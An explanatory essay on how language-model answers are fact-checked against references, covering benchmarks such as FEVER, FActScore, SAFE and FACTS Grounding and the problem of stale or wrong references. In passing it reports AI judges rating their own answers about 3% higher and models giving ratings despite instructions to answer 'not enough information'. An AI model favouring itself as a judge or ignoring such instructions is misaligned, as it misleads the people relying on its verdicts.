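# When the fact checker knows less than the model it checks

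## How claims are checked against a reference

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes give false answers to factual questions. Developers, researchers and journalists measure how often this happens by comparing the models' statements with a reference, such as an encyclopedia, a set of web pages, a supplied document or an answer key (the stored answers used to grade a test). The checker, which decides whether a claim is true, can be a person, a program or another AI model. Professional fact-checkers work in a similar way. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 121 works, cites ethnographic research in American newsrooms which found that fact-checkers check claims against sources they already accept and seldom compare them with the world directly. A checker therefore inherits the gaps and mistakes of its sources, which matters more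 as models come to know things that their checkers do not.

In November 2025 PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, published a review of Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk had launched two weeks earlier. Tuquero (2025) reported in *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* that many entries copied Wikipedia almost word for word and that the added material often had bad sources or none. One new line about a death in 2021 cited a magazine article from 2017. The original version of the review also listed a factual error. Grokipedia's entry on the Nobel physics prize included the uncited sentence "Physics is traditionally the first award presented in the Nobel Prize ceremony", which PolitiFact judged apparently wrong because the medicine prize had come first in recent years.

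The sentence was right. Medicine comes first when the prizes are announced. In 2025 it opened the week and physics followed on Tuesday, according to AP's *The Nobel Prize in medicine will be announced Monday* (2025). The December ceremony in Stockholm follows a different order. The *Preliminary schedule for the 2024 Nobel Prize award ceremony* (2024) puts physics first, and the *Preliminary schedule for the 2025 Nobel Prize award ceremony* (2025) lists physics at 16:17 and medicine third, at 16:36. The *Programme* (2020) for an earlier Nobel Week explains that this is the order in which Alfred Nobel's will names the categories.

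In *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough*, Mike Caulfield describes how he found the mistake. He teaches students to check sources, wanted a good example of an AI error for them, and assumed that PolitiFact was right. To identify the type of error, he ran the sentence through Deep Background, a prompt of about 3,500 words that makes a commercial language model search for evidence and then stress-test its first answer. The first round returned the ceremony programme and a verdict that Grokipedia was correct. The second pointed to the separate order of the announcements as a likely source of confusion. Caulfield then checked a recording of the ceremony. PolitiFact confirmed the point with Nobel Foundation staff and published a correction on 5 December 2025. The episode does not prove that AI tools generally check better than people do, since the free version of Google's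 AI Mode also confused the two orders when Caulfield gave it the same sentence.

The list of announcements was current and accurate, but Grokipedia's sentence was not about announcements. Caulfield guesses that somebody read "presented" as "announced", looked up an announcement schedule and took it as confirmation. A better reference would not have helped, because the person was checking the wrong claim. Automated checkers make the same kind of mistake. *Trification* (2025), which describes a checking system that plans its searches as a tree, reports a failure on the claim that there were 331 episodes of the TV series in which Julianna Margulies played Carol Hathaway. The system took this to mean that Margulies appeared in all 331. Professional fact-checkers try to prevent such errors by writing the claim out in checkable form before they gather any evidence. Kekatos and colleagues find that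 automated pipelines mostly lack this stage.

### From an answer to a score

A single sentence about the Nobel ceremony is easy to check, at least in principle, but a paragraph is harder because it can mix true and false claims. Suppose someone asks a model about Ines Varga, an invented chemist, and the model replies: "Ines Varga is a Hungarian chemist, born in Szeged in 1961. She heads the Tisza Institute and plays the cello in an amateur quartet."

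The checker, usually a second language model, begins by splitting the answer into atomic claims, each stating a single fact. Varga's two sentences yield six. Splitting is mostly easy. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 such claims by hand and found one that misstated the original answer, 13 that made no sense without their context, and three omissions. But *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that a splitter that alters a claim may produce a true statement the answer never contained, and the model then gets credit for it. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) inadvertently alter a claim this way in *CAAFC*, where they split "Earth is a blue, flat star" into three atomic claims, the last of which is that Earth is round.

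The checker next retrieves passages relevant to each claim. FActScore (2023), which set the pattern for later systems, searches only Wikipedia, while its successors search more widely. In *LLMpedia* (2026), language models wrote an encyclopedia from memory and a checker then audited it. The checker searches only by the name of an article's subject, so that errors in the article cannot bias the search towards pages that agree with them.

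The checker then compares each claim with what it has found and gives one of three verdicts. *Supported* means that the reference backs the claim, *refuted* that the reference contradicts it, and *not enough information* that it does neither. Say that the reference here is an encyclopedia article on Varga:

| Atomic claim | The encyclopedia article | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Varga is a chemist | calls her a chemist | supported |
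| Varga is Hungarian | calls her Hungarian | supported |
| She was born in Szeged | gives Szeged | supported |
| She was born in 1961 | gives 1963 | refuted |
| She heads the Tisza Institute | names Pál Kemény as head | refuted |
| She plays the cello in an amateur quartet | does not mention music | not enough information |

Last, the checker computes a score, most commonly the share of claims that the reference supports. With *S* claims supported, *R* refuted and *N* left open, the score is *S* / (*S* + *R* + *N*), here 3/6 or 50%. *It's All Training* (2026) scores its models this way and notes that an answer typically contains 5 to 25 atomic claims, so a model that gives more detail has more claims checked. Other rules are stricter. Eldifrawi and colleagues call a whole statement false if any of its atomic claims is false, so under their rule Varga's biography is false.

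AI companies use the same routine on their own products. For its GPT-5 models, OpenAI had an earlier model, o3, list the factual claims in each answer, look them up on the web in batches of ten, and mark them true, false or unsure. OpenAI then reported the error rate per claim.

Even with a perfect reference, a fact checker can find the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separated failures to find evidence from failures to use it. They gave a small open model 293 claims from public fact-checking datasets, first with stores of evidence so small that almost any search would succeed. With these stores, a single search found the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" to 34 claims that had a definite answer, and it had the full evidence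 for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the model declined to decide. In the other 18, it reached a verdict, but rules meant to catch unsupported verdicts overturned it.

In one example, the claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country. The search found the sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions. The model's written reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted, but the model entered "supported" in the verdict field. The safeguard then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage backed "supported".

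Finding the right evidence also matters when the collection is realistically large. When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small stores with full collections, including some twenty million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) gave the models the right evidence in place of what their search had returned, which raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. A wrong verdict is therefore weak evidence of a bad reference. Before blaming the source, someone has to examine which passage the checker read and how it interpreted the claim.

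### Stale, incomplete and wrong references

If all six claims about Varga are true, the model should have scored 100% instead of 50%. The encyclopedia article caused the whole difference, in three separate ways.

The article is *stale* on the institute. Kemény ran it until Varga took over in the spring, and nobody has updated the page. Most references have a built-in lag like this. *FactNet* (2026), a large database drawn from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikidata, lists the delays in order: an event happens, an editor records it in Wikidata, somebody adds it to a Wikipedia article, and later a frozen copy of the encyclopedia becomes available to researchers.

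Whether an entry is stale depends on the reference time, the date for which the checker has to judge the claim. For a claim about who ran the Tisza Institute last January, the old article is correct. Newer evidence can mislead. Eldifrawi and colleagues discuss a claim, labelled true in a public dataset, that the US Surgeon General "previously said" masks do not protect the general public from the coronavirus. They consider the dataset's evidence outdated because a later article reports that officials reversed the early guidance. Three language models given that article labelled the claim false. But the reversal does not change what the Surgeon General had said before it, so the older label seems better.

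The article contains no error, but it is *incomplete* because it does not cover the cello. Such gaps are very common when a model can write about anything. In the audit for *LLMpedia*, Wikipedia had no article on 43% of the subjects.

The birth year is wrong because a typing error turned 1961 into 1963, so it was never true. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) found real errors in Wikidata while using it as the source of answers for a test of obscure facts. Wikidata gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College and Wikipedia gave 2017; after cross-checking, Li kept 2017. If 2015 had stayed in the answer key, the test would have marked down every model that gave the correct year. Other answer keys contain similar errors.

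### False alarms and misses

A checker errs either by rejecting a true claim, which is a false alarm, or by accepting a false one, which is a miss. PolitiFact's verdict on the Nobel sentence was a false alarm because PolitiFact misread the claim, though its reference was sound.

Stale and wrong entries in the reference can cause both false alarms and misses, depending on what the model writes. The verdicts on Varga's birth year and on her post are false alarms. A second model that learned from the same encyclopedia article might write that Varga was born in 1963 and that Kemény runs the institute. The checker would mark both false claims as supported, so both verdicts would be misses. The second model would score better than the first, even though it knows less. Its errors would also be less likely to be found, because people who audit a checker tend to start with the claims it rejected.

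An incomplete reference causes errors because of how the checker treats claims the reference doesn't mention. The checker labelled the cello claim "not enough information", which accurately describes the evidence. But the 50% score counted that label the same as a falsehood, so an accurate label became a false alarm. A more lenient rule that passes any claim the reference doesn't contradict would have accepted the cello, but it would also have accepted a violin.

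*Turkish Multimodal Video Fact-Checking* (2026) reports both mistakes in one system, which compares a news claim with a description of the accompanying video. In one case, the claim presented real but old footage of a flood as current. The description did not mention a date, and the system passed the claim because nothing actively contradicted it, although other evidence it had gathered dated the flood to 2019. In another case, the claim was true but the video did not show it, and the system treated that absence as a contradiction. The system rejected 61% of the true articles that its visual check had flagged with a contradiction.

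Even when the reference addresses a claim, missing context can cause a checker to miss an error. Eldifrawi and colleagues found a dialogue in a test set in which one speaker calls Michael Jackson's book of poems *Dancing the Dream* a favourite song. The stored evidence recorded only that Jackson wrote it, so the exchange was labelled factual.

### What a model can know that its reference lacks

For the Varga answer, the model was right and the reference was wrong. People usually expect the opposite when they check facts, but there are ordinary reasons why this happens.

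A language model retains much of the information in its training data. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. It is distinct from information in a document that someone gives the model. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) uses the example of a model recalling, without looking it up, that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

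Training data is far broader than any one encyclopedia. Li tested 201 models on questions ranging from the capital of Norway to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists, and found that recall of rare facts keeps improving with model size. For years, Li had also asked new models about a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones from the 2023 contest. A checker using a general encyclopedia would have trouble distinguishing the real names from the invented ones.

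The model's training data may also be newer than the reference. Training data that runs to the summer may include Varga's appointment, which cannot appear in a copy of the encyclopedia from January.

Many models also search the web themselves, as Caulfield's did when it brought up the ceremony programme, so they may consult pages outside the reference. OpenAI had people independently assess claims that its web-searching grader had extracted from ChatGPT's answers. The people and the grader agreed on 75% of the claims. When OpenAI reviewed the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to identify more of the real errors than the people had. OpenAI was judging its own tool and gives no count, but its finding shows that the human verdicts were not a reliable standard for judging the grader.

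By reasoning, a model can arrive at a true statement that no reference contains, such as the answer to a sum or a conclusion from two facts that never appear on the same page. Reasoning also helps it recall facts it has already learned. Ma and Hewitt found that telling models to think step by step improved their recall of facts, and that training them to reason about such questions improved it further.

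A model's memory still can't be trusted on any given point. In Li's test, GPT-5.5 Pro answered wrongly on 2% of the questions of middling obscurity and 76% of the most obscure, which Li designed to be beyond every current model. Claude Fable 5 was wrong on 20% of the most obscure questions. A model at the edge of its knowledge may indicate that or invent an answer, and an invented answer reads just like a rare fact. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) checked a random sample of claims from encyclopedia articles that three families of models had written from memory. The references supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted only about 1%, and were insufficient to settle the other 30.5%, which could be either obscure knowledge or plausible fabrication.

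### Three views of what to do

On one view, a claim is correct if the reference chosen beforehand supports it, and the score measures only agreement with that reference.

Another approach is to treat the reference as evidence that the checker can overrule. If they find a better source, or a good enough argument in the model's favour, they may accept a claim that the reference contradicts.

The remaining approach is to look for methods that do not require the checker to know the answer. Researchers call this scalable oversight. It is meant to let a weaker supervisor reliably judge a stronger model, for instance by hearing two models argue for opposite answers.

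## The view that the named source decides

Suppose two people check the answer about Ines Varga against the encyclopedia article, and one of them knows her. The article gives her birth year as 1963, so the stranger marks "born in 1961" as refuted. The acquaintance went to Varga's sixtieth birthday party in 2021 and marks the same claim as supported. The acquaintance is right, but someone who reads the two verdicts has no way to tell. If both had agreed beforehand to follow the article, they would have returned the same wrong verdict.

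Defenders of the rule accept that drawback because anyone with the same copy of the article can repeat the check. An auditor who doubts the verdict can read the line it is based on, and Varga can raise that line with the encyclopedia's editors. Settling a dispute with the acquaintance would mean deciding whose memory to trust.

The rule also keeps the checker's own beliefs out of the verdict. This matters especially when the checker is a language model, because its memory may contain the same mistakes as the model it grades, and nobody can look up where they came from. If verdicts relied on that memory, the standard would also change whenever a developer replaced the checker with a newer model.

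Some researchers prefer the rule because they doubt that anyone can apply a more ambitious one. *Attributed Question Answering* (2022), a study of systems that back their answers with sources, says it is extremely hard to judge whether all but the simplest claims are factual. The study therefore tests whether the source backs the answer. It follows rating guidelines from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), which tell raters to leave the source's correctness and trustworthiness for a separate assessment.

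### Five versions of the rule

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) applied the rule to single sentences. It introduced a dataset of 185,445 claims to be checked against a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia. Annotators wrote the claims by rewording sentences from the openings of popular articles, often changing the meaning. Other annotators, who did not know which sentence a claim came from, labelled it supported, refuted or not enough information. For the first two labels, they also had to select the sentences that justified the verdict. Programs tested on FEVER had to find such sentences too. The best program in the original paper labelled 51% of claims correctly, but only 32% when it also had to produce the right evidence.

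Thorne and colleagues kept annotators from using their own knowledge even where it seemed harmless. Wikipedia called Shakira a Colombian singer, but they advised annotators to label the claim that she is Canadian "not enough information", because people can hold two citizenships and the sentence did not rule that out. By that standard, an article that names Pál Kemény as head of the Tisza Institute does not quite refute the claim that Varga heads it, since an institute can have two heads.

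Fixing the source made the verdicts fairly repeatable. Five annotators labelled each of 7,506 claims, and their agreement came to 0.68 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Annotators shared the same reference but didn't all read the same parts of it, and they overlooked some evidence. Ordinary annotators found 72% of the relevant sentences that expert annotators identified by searching all of Wikipedia without a suggested time limit. A competition later that year partly remedied this. When a competing program found evidence missing from the dataset, annotators assessed it and the organisers used it to extend the test set, according to *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018). *FEVEROUS* (2021), the successor dataset, added Wikipedia's tables to the reference.

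By 2023 the claims to check came in paragraphs written by language models. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) had models write biographies and scored each biography by the share of its atomic claims that Wikipedia supported. A model's score is the average over its answers, excluding refusals. The method relies on three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the reference supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the reference does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly fit these assumptions. ChatGPT scored 58%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored only 71%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, keeps all three assumptions.

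Relying on Wikipedia limited the method to subjects that have an article. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) introduced SAFE, which uses Google Search instead. A language model splits the answer into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, drops those irrelevant to the question, and judges the rest from search results. SAFE's verdicts matched the human labels from FActScore on 72% of about 16,000 claims. Wei and colleagues re-examined 100 randomly chosen disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76 of them.

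This is good evidence that an automatic checker can match hired annotators, but it is odd evidence for the view that the named source decides. Min and colleagues told their annotators to use Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the web, so some of the disagreements probably came from the references. Wei and colleagues also needed a standard separate from both to say which verdict was correct.

Search results also change, so nobody can repeat a SAFE check exactly. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for invented content, matches the source to the purpose of the test, using search to check whether an answer is correct on current information and a fixed reference to check whether a model departs from its training data. The choice may have little effect on totals. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google Search with a Wikipedia search in its experiments to save money, and its counts correlated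 with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. However, totals can correlate even when the verdicts on individual claims differ.

*VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) kept Google Search but changed which claims get checked. SAFE was designed to check every claim, including "3.2 is a number". From one text about Longwood House, it extracted four overlapping claims: that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. VeriScore extracts only claims about a specific event or state of affairs. Annotators preferred SAFE's list of claims in 26 of 360 side-by-side judgments.

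VeriScore counts a claim as supported only if the search results back every part of it and contradict none. People applied this test to 320 claims and found 55% supported and 2.8% contradicted. The search results left nearly all the others undecided, and Song and colleagues grouped those with the contradicted ones as "unsupported".

A model can raise its FActScore by writing less, a weakness that Min and colleagues acknowledged in the paper. VeriScore corrects this with a scoring method taken from SAFE. With *S* supported claims out of *n*, precision is *P* = *S*/*n*. Recall is *R* = *S*/*K*, capped at 1, where *K* is the number of claims expected of a full answer, and the score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Varga's biography has three supported claims out of six, so if *K* = 6, then *P*, *R* and the score are all 0.5. If the model had written only the three supported claims, it would have scored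 1 under FActScore but 0.67 under VeriScore.

The FACTS Grounding benchmark, from January 2025, uses no search. For *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,719 requests, each with a document. The model must answer only from that document, even if it conflicts with what the model learned elsewhere. An answer fails if it contains even one ungrounded claim. AI judges also disqualify answers that avoid errors only by being vague, such as a summary of a financial report that mentions that the company "faced challenges".

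Suppose that the encyclopedia article on Varga served as the reference for all five methods. The same two sentences would then receive these results:

| Method | Usual reference | Rule | Varga's biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Wikipedia, June 2017 | one of three labels per claim, with evidence | 3 supported, 1 refuted, 2 not enough information |
| FActScore | Wikipedia | share of claims supported | 50% |
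| SAFE | Google Search | share supported, balanced against length | 0.5 if *K* = 6 |
| VeriScore | Google Search | the same, for checkable claims only | 0.5 if *K* = 6 |
| FACTS Grounding | the supplied document | every claim needs support | fails |

A judge can still err when it checks answers against a fixed document. Jacovi and colleagues compared their three AI judges with human ratings and found that each judge passed between 32% and 56% of the answers that people had rated ungrounded. The models also rated their own answers about 3% higher than those of other models, which is why the benchmark averages several judges.

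*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Its published rates imply that, of the 68 ungrounded answers in a new set of 320, the old judges passed between 48 and 58 when they used the earlier prompt, while Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 and GPT-5 passed 22. But GPT-5 also rejected 69 of the 252 grounded answers. So although the rule is the same for everyone, a developer who repeats the check with another judge can get noticeably different results.

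The new leaderboard also scores grounding separately from memory and from web search, because a model can be good at one and poor at another. Claude 4.5 Opus, for instance, scored 62% when it had to keep to a document and 31% when it had to answer from memory.

### A verdict with a date

FEVER used a dated copy of Wikipedia, but a live web search has no fixed date. If an annotator searched in January and found Kemény at the head of the Tisza Institute, the answer key will mark Varga's appointment as false for as long as people use the test. The checkers being tested are not told that the label dates from January.

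One solution is to avoid facts that change. For the memory test in the new FACTS suite, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that name a date or have permanent answers. For the search test, they dropped questions whose answers might change within five years.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) kept questions whose answers can change and dated the labels. Their benchmark, JSFactCheckBench, appeared in October 2026 and draws on 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. The answers to 46% of these questions can change over time, and some can change quickly, such as whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app. Leaving out the changeable questions would have removed almost half the set.

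For each question, the researchers collected two answers from a pool of eleven language models. They split the 170 answers into 1,913 claims and gave each a reference time, usually the day they gathered the evidence. A claim counts as supported if the evidence backs it as of that day. One answer said that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money. The benchmark records this claim as refuted as of 15 February 2026 and includes the passage that says the service is free. The reference time specifies the date for which a checker should judge the claim, but a page used as evidence may still be out of date.

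The benchmark also fixes in advance which websites count. Niwa and colleagues wanted an outside institution to have vetted every source, so that annotators would not have to decide whom to trust. Their list has 1,397 domains. It includes domain types that the Japanese registry gives only to verified bodies, such as ministries, universities and companies. It also includes the sites of national newspaper association members and of firms listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The rest are sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly in articles on topics such as politics and disasters. The researchers excluded two fact-checking sites because their articles might reveal the verdict.

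Three professional annotators read up to ten pages for each claim and recorded the passage that decided it. The evidence supported 49% of the claims, refuted 13% and left 29% open. The remaining 9% were opinions and other statements that nobody could check. When two further annotators relabelled 50 claims from the recorded passages, all three sets of labels matched for 94% of them. Each claim cost about $7.50.

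Niwa and colleagues then tested four small open models and two commercial ones as checkers, and reported macro F1 for each. For a label such as "refuted", precision is the share of the checker's "refuted" verdicts that match the answer key, and recall is the share of the key's refuted claims that the checker catches. F1 combines the two by the same formula that VeriScore uses. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A checker that called every claim in this benchmark "supported" would label 53% of the checkable claims correctly, but its macro F1 would be only 0.23.

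| What the checker received with the claim | Four open models | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.44–0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| the deciding passage | 0.69–0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| the page containing the passage | 0.57–0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| excerpts from up to ten pages | 0.46–0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The six models' scores differed by at most 0.08 when they were given the deciding passage. The gap between the best and the worst grew to 0.25 when they had to pick the right source from several pages. The commercial models scored almost the same with ten pages as with one, while the open models lost up to 0.11. None of the models had to run a search. The researchers supplied the pages and made sure the deciding passage was among them, whereas a real search can fail to find it.

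Stating the reference time moved scores by at most 0.06, and only three of the six models showed a reliable effect. Context had a much larger effect on the open models, whose scores fell sharply when they were also given the question and the full answer from which the claim came. One of them, LLM-jp-4, called 54% of claims supported without this context and 93% with it, although the prompt warned that the answer might be wrong. The checker had the deciding passage in both cases. An instruction is evidently not enough to keep the checker's own beliefs, or those of the model it is checking, out of the verdict.

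Only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question. All six models checked these less accurately than background details, by 4 to 12 percentage points, though the gap was statistically reliable for only three. This undermines FActScore's assumption that all claims matter equally, since a checker can have a good average because of the details and still do badly on the claims that answer the question.

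### A reference that contains the verdict

The largest gain from a well-chosen reference comes from *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025). DeVerna, Yan and colleagues asked 15 language models to reproduce the ratings PolitiFact gave to political claims between 2007 and 2024, on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They then repeated the test with a program that searched 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact's own articles and added the most similar ones to the prompt for each claim.

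The summaries raised the macro F1 of OpenAI's o3-mini from 0.27 to 0.90 and that of GPT-4o from 0.26 to 0.90. Without the summaries, reasoning models did only slightly better than ordinary ones. Web search helped OpenAI's models considerably, and the search version of GPT-4o reached 0.76 without the summaries and 0.92 with them. Google's models gained nothing from searching.

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* quotes the researchers' conclusion that models are limited by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. The experiment doesn't really show this, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and for 96% of the claims, the top three summaries included the one about that claim. A model could score very well by finding the matching summary and copying the verdict. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, couldn't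 do even this reliably and never scored above 0.44.

Niwa and colleagues excluded fact-checking sites so that their models would have the deciding passage but no ready-made verdict. The models scored 0.69 to 0.77. The two studies differ in language, labels and models, so their scores can't be compared directly. But the Japanese scores are probably a better guide to how well a model judges evidence, and the American scores to how well it looks up an existing verdict.

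Looking up old judgments is still useful because people repeat political claims long after a fact-checker has checked them. A program that recognises an old claim in new words saves a journalist from checking it again. Web search may work partly this way too. GPT-4o's search version linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers, even when it had no summaries.

### Claims that nobody has checked

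The obvious objection is that this works only for claims someone has already checked. A database of PolitiFact's verdicts cannot help with a claim PolitiFact has never examined. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not specifically test breaking news, and that results there may be worse. They also told the models to answer "not enough information" when the summaries were irrelevant, but the models often gave a rating anyway.

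Checking new claims by hand is expensive. At 7.50 dollars per claim and about eleven claims per answer, the procedure behind JSFactCheckBench costs roughly 85 dollars for each answer. That is affordable for a benchmark of 170 answers, but not for the everyday output of a chatbot.

Defenders can reply that the objection confuses two kinds of reference. A collection of verdicts covers only claims somebody has checked, whereas an encyclopedia or a ministry's website covers anything somebody has written down. Nobody had published verdicts on the claims in JSFactCheckBench, yet the approved websites settled 62% of them. In FACTS Grounding, the user always supplies the document.

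This answers the usual objection but not a narrower version of it. The annotators had about nine pages for each claim, and 29% of the claims still stayed open. A true claim can stay open because no approved site mentions it, and models that can state more facts than their references contain will produce more such claims.

### Supported and true

The methods above test whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Min and colleagues say so openly. In their view, the truth of a statement should depend on a source that users trust, so they check only whether that source supports it.

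Their own data show that support and truth can differ considerably. They examined 30 claims by PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as not supported. Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. In seven cases the annotators had inferred an error from missing information, for example because neither the page on the actress Julia Faye nor the one on the film *Cleopatra* mentioned the other. The annotators had mislabeled three. In another case, PerplexityAI had written that the film *Kick* won Sajid Nadiadwala several awards for a debut director. A sentence in Wikipedia said the same, but a table there correctly listed only one. The rule that the source decides can't settle a claim when the source contradicts itself.

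Defenders answer that they promise only to check whether the source supports the claim. The attribution guidelines leave the quality of the source to a separate assessment. Niwa and colleagues warn that their labels depend on evidence from a particular time and do not guarantee that a claim is still true. They also tell people not to use the dataset as a source of facts.

That promise is enough for many purposes. One request in FACTS Grounding pairs a text about medical marijuana cases with a question about what the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, concluded. A lawyer who asks this wants to know what the text says. If the model instead reports a different ruling from its training data, it has failed the task even if the answer is accurate.

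The people who publish the scores don't always keep to the modest version of this view. Jacovi and colleagues label a grounded answer "accurate" and call the result a factuality score. Min and colleagues define their measure relative to Wikipedia and then describe commercial models as "riddled with errors". Most of those errors were probably real, since the models of 2023 invented a great deal. But as models improve, mistakes and gaps in the reference will account for a growing share of unsupported claims.

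A model that repeats a reference's mistakes can also score higher than one that answers correctly, as with Varga's birth year. The rule does let the better model's developer complain, because the verdict identifies the line it was based on. But the complaint has to go to the encyclopedia, and until its editors correct the year, everyone who repeats the check will get the same wrong result.

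## The view that the source can be overruled

Suppose the person checking Varga's biography finds her birth certificate, which gives 1961. A checker who treats the encyclopedia as evidence compares the two documents and accepts 1961 because the certificate is closer to the event.

PolitiFact did much the same when it asked the Nobel Foundation about the order of the ceremony and then corrected its article. People consult a reference because it is usually right, but that is a poor reason to follow it where better evidence shows it is wrong. This argument gets stronger as models improve.

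### What a disagreement is evidence of

Let *e* be the share of questions to which the reference gives a wrong answer. Let *a* be the probability that the model is right, and assume that it is the same whether or not the reference is wrong. The model is then right and the reference wrong with probability *ea*, while the reverse happens with probability (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*). Among the disagreements where exactly one side is right, the reference is at fault with probability

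*ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)).

An error rate of 5% is realistic for some references. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) found that a benchmark about long documents pointed to the wrong pages for 5.5% of the questions sampled. With *e* = 5%, 10,000 questions would turn out like this:

| Model's accuracy | Only the model is right | Only the reference is right | Reference at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
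| 50% | 250 | 4,750 | 5% |
| 95% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 99% | 495 | 95 | 84% |

The reference is equally accurate in all three rows. As the model improves, fewer disagreements come from its mistakes, while the reference's mistakes remain. Once the model errs less often than the reference, most disagreements come from the reference's mistakes. A checker who always sides with the reference settles 95% of disagreements correctly in the first row and 16% in the last.

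What matters is the model's accuracy on the kind of claim in dispute. In Li's test, GPT-5.5 Pro got 2% of moderately obscure facts wrong and 76% of the most obscure ones. If all its other answers were right, the formula puts the reference at fault in 72% of disputes over the moderately obscure facts and under 2% of disputes over the most obscure. References probably make more mistakes about obscure subjects too, but even at *e* = 20% the second figure would only rise to 7%. So a model's good record on familiar subjects is little reason to trust it over an encyclopedia about a minor chemist.

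The formula also assumes that the checker has understood both sides, which PolitiFact at first had not.

### When the model learned from the reference

The formula fails when the model and the reference make the same mistakes, especially when the model learned from the same faulty source. A model trained on the encyclopedia article is likely to repeat the article's error, 1963, leaving no disagreement to investigate.

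Suppose a model gets 99% of questions right where the reference is right, but repeats four in five of the reference's errors. If 500 of the reference's 10,000 entries are wrong, only 100 of those errors now show up as disagreements, alongside 95 mistakes of the model's own. The odds that the model is right in a dispute are back to about even. The other 400 errors look confirmed, because the model and the reference seem independent and give the same answer.

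DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) documents a model that had absorbed a false article this way. DFRLab is part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and studies influence operations. It gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of a January 2023 article in which the Russian state outlet RT spread a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl, a public web archive from which many developers take training data, had saved the article at least 17 times that year. Anyone who asked this model about the story and then found RT's page would not have found an independent source.

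A page in the archive does not always leave such a trace. Common Crawl also held nearly 10,000 pages from a site called Reliable Russian News, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce its articles.

### Reliability and date

A checker who may overrule the reference needs some way to decide when to do so, which is a skill in itself. Caulfield attributes the vast majority of the errors he sees in AI answers to models combining search results badly or giving the wrong sources too much weight.

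Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, break the weighing of sources into six steps. The first three check whether the main claim cites a relevant page, whether at least two cited pages support it, and whether those pages trace back to separate origins. The fourth checks for conflict among the sources. If they agree, the fifth checks whether the answer overstates or understates that agreement, and the test ends there. If they conflict, the fifth checks whether the answer attributes each position to its source, and the sixth checks whether the answer weighs the sources' authority, dates and internal consistency.

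Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, argue that no ranking of sources is right in every context. They cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. Even an official record can be good evidence that somebody submitted a claim but much weaker evidence that the claim is true. Caulfield describes how Grokipedia repeated easily debunked claims about the work of the researcher Renée DiResta, which apparently came from material entered into congressional proceedings.

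Newer evidence deserves more weight only if it concerns the same claim. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) discusses a dataset entry on whether drugs for attention deficit disorder raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The dataset's answer is no, in line with a 2011 study. Later studies with longer follow-up reported a modest rise in cardiovascular disease. They are a reason to recheck the entry, but they also counted conditions such as high blood pressure, so they do not directly contradict the older finding about serious events.

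### Copies count once

If ten websites give Varga's birth year as 1963 but nine of them copied it from the encyclopedia, the checker has only one source to weigh against the birth certificate.

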